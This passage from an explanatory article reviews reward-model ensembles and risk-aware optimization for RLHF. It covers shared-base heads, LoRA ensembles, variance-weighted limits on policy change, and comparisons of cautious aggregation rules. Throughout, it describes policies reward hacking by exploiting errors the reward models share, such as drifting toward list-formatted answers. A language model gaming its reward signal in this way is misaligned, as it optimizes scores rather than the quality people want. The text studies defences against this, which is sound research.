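The labels differ too. Random label reversals don't consistently favour any kind of response, while human annotators can have a slight but systematic preference for longer responses, which every ensemble member then learns. The amount of training may also matter. Coste and colleagues tracked policies during a fixed number of steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence for each KL penalty. They note that a policy partway through training may not yet have earned as much reward as is possible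 at its distance from the initial policy. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes several that need less compute. Some use ensembles of small scoring heads on one shared base, and others use ensembles whose members are trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA). A Bayesian last layer replaces the ensemble with an estimate of the uncertainty in one scoring layer's weights.

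An ensemble of ten heads on a shared base takes much less training time and memory than ten separate models. Banerjee and colleagues spent 51 hours training their first reward model on four GPUs, then seven more hours training ten heads on its frozen base. The heads and base together take up about 9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate models.

Heads on a shared base also share its errors. If the base turns a response into features φ and head i has weights wᵢ, the average of the heads' scores is

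(w₁ · φ + … + w_k · φ)/k = w̄ · φ,

where w̄ is the average of the weights. The mean of any number of linear heads is thus just another linear head. If the features don't distinguish a correct answer from one that merely sounds confident, no combination of heads can do so.

Small nonlinear heads can differ more, but they still use the same features. *RewardUQ* trains them with a penalty that pulls each one towards its own random starting weights, which helps keep them different. How much they disagree then depends partly on how strong the developer makes the penalty.

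LoRA lets each member change the features as well. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than linear heads. But the members still start from the same base model, so they resemble the fine-tuning ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues more than the pretraining ensembles. *RewardUQ* found that model size and starting point affected results most, and it recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. This may make each member more accurate, but it also gives the members another source of shared error.

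Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single model. The method generally works only for models fine-tuned from the same base, because the weights of separately pretrained networks don't correspond to one another. The merged model returns only one score, so the developer can no longer lower the reward where the original models disagreed.

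### Moving less where scores are uncertain

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement to limit how far the policy moves. They assume that a redrawn reward model's scores follow a normal distribution centred on the true rewards, with covariance matrix Σ. Let d be the change in the probability of each response. The estimated gain from that change then has a variance of dᵀΣd, and the method limits this variance to

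½ · dᵀΣd ≤ ε.

If the errors are independent, dᵀΣd is the sum of d(y)² · σ²(y) over all responses y. A change in the probability of a response with an uncertain score therefore uses up more of the allowance. As long as no probability reaches zero, the best change for each response is proportional to

(R(y) − c) / σ²(y),

where R(y) is the estimated reward and c is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to the certain ones.

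Suppose three responses score 3, 1 and 2, with variances of 9, 1 and 1. An ordinary limit on the size of the change would shift probability from the second response to the first. The weighted limit gives c ≈ 1.58 and probability changes proportional to 0.16, −0.58 and 0.42. Nearly three quarters of the probability that leaves the second response goes to the third, whose score is lower than the first's but much more certain.

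Banerjee and colleagues prove that, among limits of this form, weighting by the covariance gives the lowest chance of a policy no better than the original. In their example with three responses, the worst response has the most uncertain score, so it often scores highest by chance. Across 1,000 simulated sets of scores, ordinary optimization made the policy worse 39% of the time, while the weighted version did so 0.15% of the time, or in one or two sets.

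That example suits the method because the uncertain response is a bad one. If it were the best, the method would be slow to move towards it. The method also needs reasonable estimates of the variances. In a simulation where ordinary optimization failed 3.4% of the time, the weighted version failed 0.8% of the time with exact variances and 2.3% with estimates from five models. With estimates from three models, which were very noisy, it failed 5.2% of the time, more often than ordinary optimization.

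The proof doesn't apply to full language model training, because the probability of any particular long response is too small for the calculation. The practical version divides each centred reward by its variance and keeps the ordinary KL penalty. Banerjee and colleagues compared this version with the theoretical optimum by choosing among sixteen responses to each of 512 prompts, where they could compute every solution exactly. When the starting policy strongly favoured some responses, the failure rate was 31.8% for ordinary optimization, 27.3% for the practical version and 23.4% for the theoretical optimum.

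They then trained two language models with reinforcement learning. Their reward model had twenty heads on a one-billion-parameter Llama base. Each run used one head as the reward and the other nineteen to estimate the variance. A separate reward model trained on human preferences measured true quality. The table shows how often the trained policy was no better than the original.

| Policy | Method | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 2 | KL limit 8 |
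|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Ordinary | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| | Variance penalty | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| | Risk-aware | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| | Variance penalty | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| | Risk-aware | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

The Qwen result is the strongest evidence for the method, but its size is uncertain. The paper reports about 20 policies behind each Qwen figure in one place and 60 to 69 in another. The KL limit is also only an upper bound, so at a limit of 8, a policy that moved by 1 nat could be compared with one that moved by 7. Part of the benefit may therefore come from moving less.

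At the tightest limit, the ordinary method's failure rate on Qwen rose from 28% to 48% when the ensemble shrank from twenty heads to five. This method doesn't use the variance estimate, so the ensembles must have differed in some other way, or chance played a large part. The risk-aware method also did worse with five heads, but its failure rate of 21.5% was still much lower than the ordinary method's.

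Banerjee and colleagues found that the variance penalty barely helped, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues, who subtracted it from the mean score of five models. Banerjee and colleagues subtracted it from a single head's score, so much of the earlier benefit may have come from averaging, which their test left out.

An earlier version of the method made results more consistent but didn't significantly change the average true reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method, and the share that ended no better than the original policy fell from 29% to 5%.

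They also tested Mistral-7B with LLM judges that returned a range of possible scores. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the failure rate fell from 36% to 7%. They defined the true reward as the midpoint of the judge's range and drew the training reward at random from that range. This setup rules out shared error, so the test can't show whether the method protects against a biased judge.

### Does a cautious rule beat a plain average?

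Afrin and Shihab recently compared six ways of using scores from five reward models and found no clear advantage for caution. The methods included taking the minimum score, penalizing variance and weighting the models based on their error covariances. The models scored up to 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and a program could check which answers were right. The researchers kept 120 of the problems for the final test.

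Selecting answers by the ensemble mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the variance penalty and 7.5% for the best single model. None of the differences from the mean was statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the policy, a small 360-million-parameter model, solved only about 3% of the problems on a typical attempt and so produced few correct answers to select.

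Using all five models instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the test problems, but the ensemble failed to choose a correct answer for most of those problems. Averaging lowered the chosen answers' inflated scores more clearly than it improved the answers. In a related test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

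These experiments used policies with at most seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. They also provide little evidence about ensembles whose members learned from different data. The closest evidence comes from Gleave and Irving, who trained ensemble members on random halves of the data, and from Formenti and colleagues, who trained preference models on separate sets of prompts. Disagreement among Formenti and colleagues' models helped identify errors but missed some.

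### What caution costs

An ensemble of k separate reward models takes about k times as much computation to score each response. A developer could instead use that computation for a larger reward model or spend the money on collecting more comparisons. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data.

Caution can also lower the reward for responses that people disagree about. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward when annotators disagree, as well as when ensemble members disagree. Suppose 60% of people would give a joke 3 points and 40% would give it −1, while everyone would give a bland reply 0.5. The joke's mean is higher, at 1.4, but subtracting half the variance lowers its reward to about −0.5, so the policy learns to favor the bland reply.

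A developer might want that result for medical advice, where a reply that harms a minority is worse than a dull one. For humour or political opinion, it would suppress answers that many people prefer. The same problem would arise if each member of an ensemble were trained on a different group of annotators. Taking the minimum score would let the least satisfied group veto any response, while taking the mean could let a majority outvote that group. More data would clarify each group's preferences but wouldn't show which rule is fairer.

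The most serious risk is false confidence. When all five models reward lists, there is no disagreement to penalize, and a developer who treats agreement as evidence of quality may let the policy move further than it otherwise would. An outside judge can help, but a reliable one may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests.

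Comparing the policy's text with the preference data can expose some shared faults without another judge. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. A simple text search would reveal this gap, but a developer would still have to think of counting lists and would need people to judge whether the new answers were worse.
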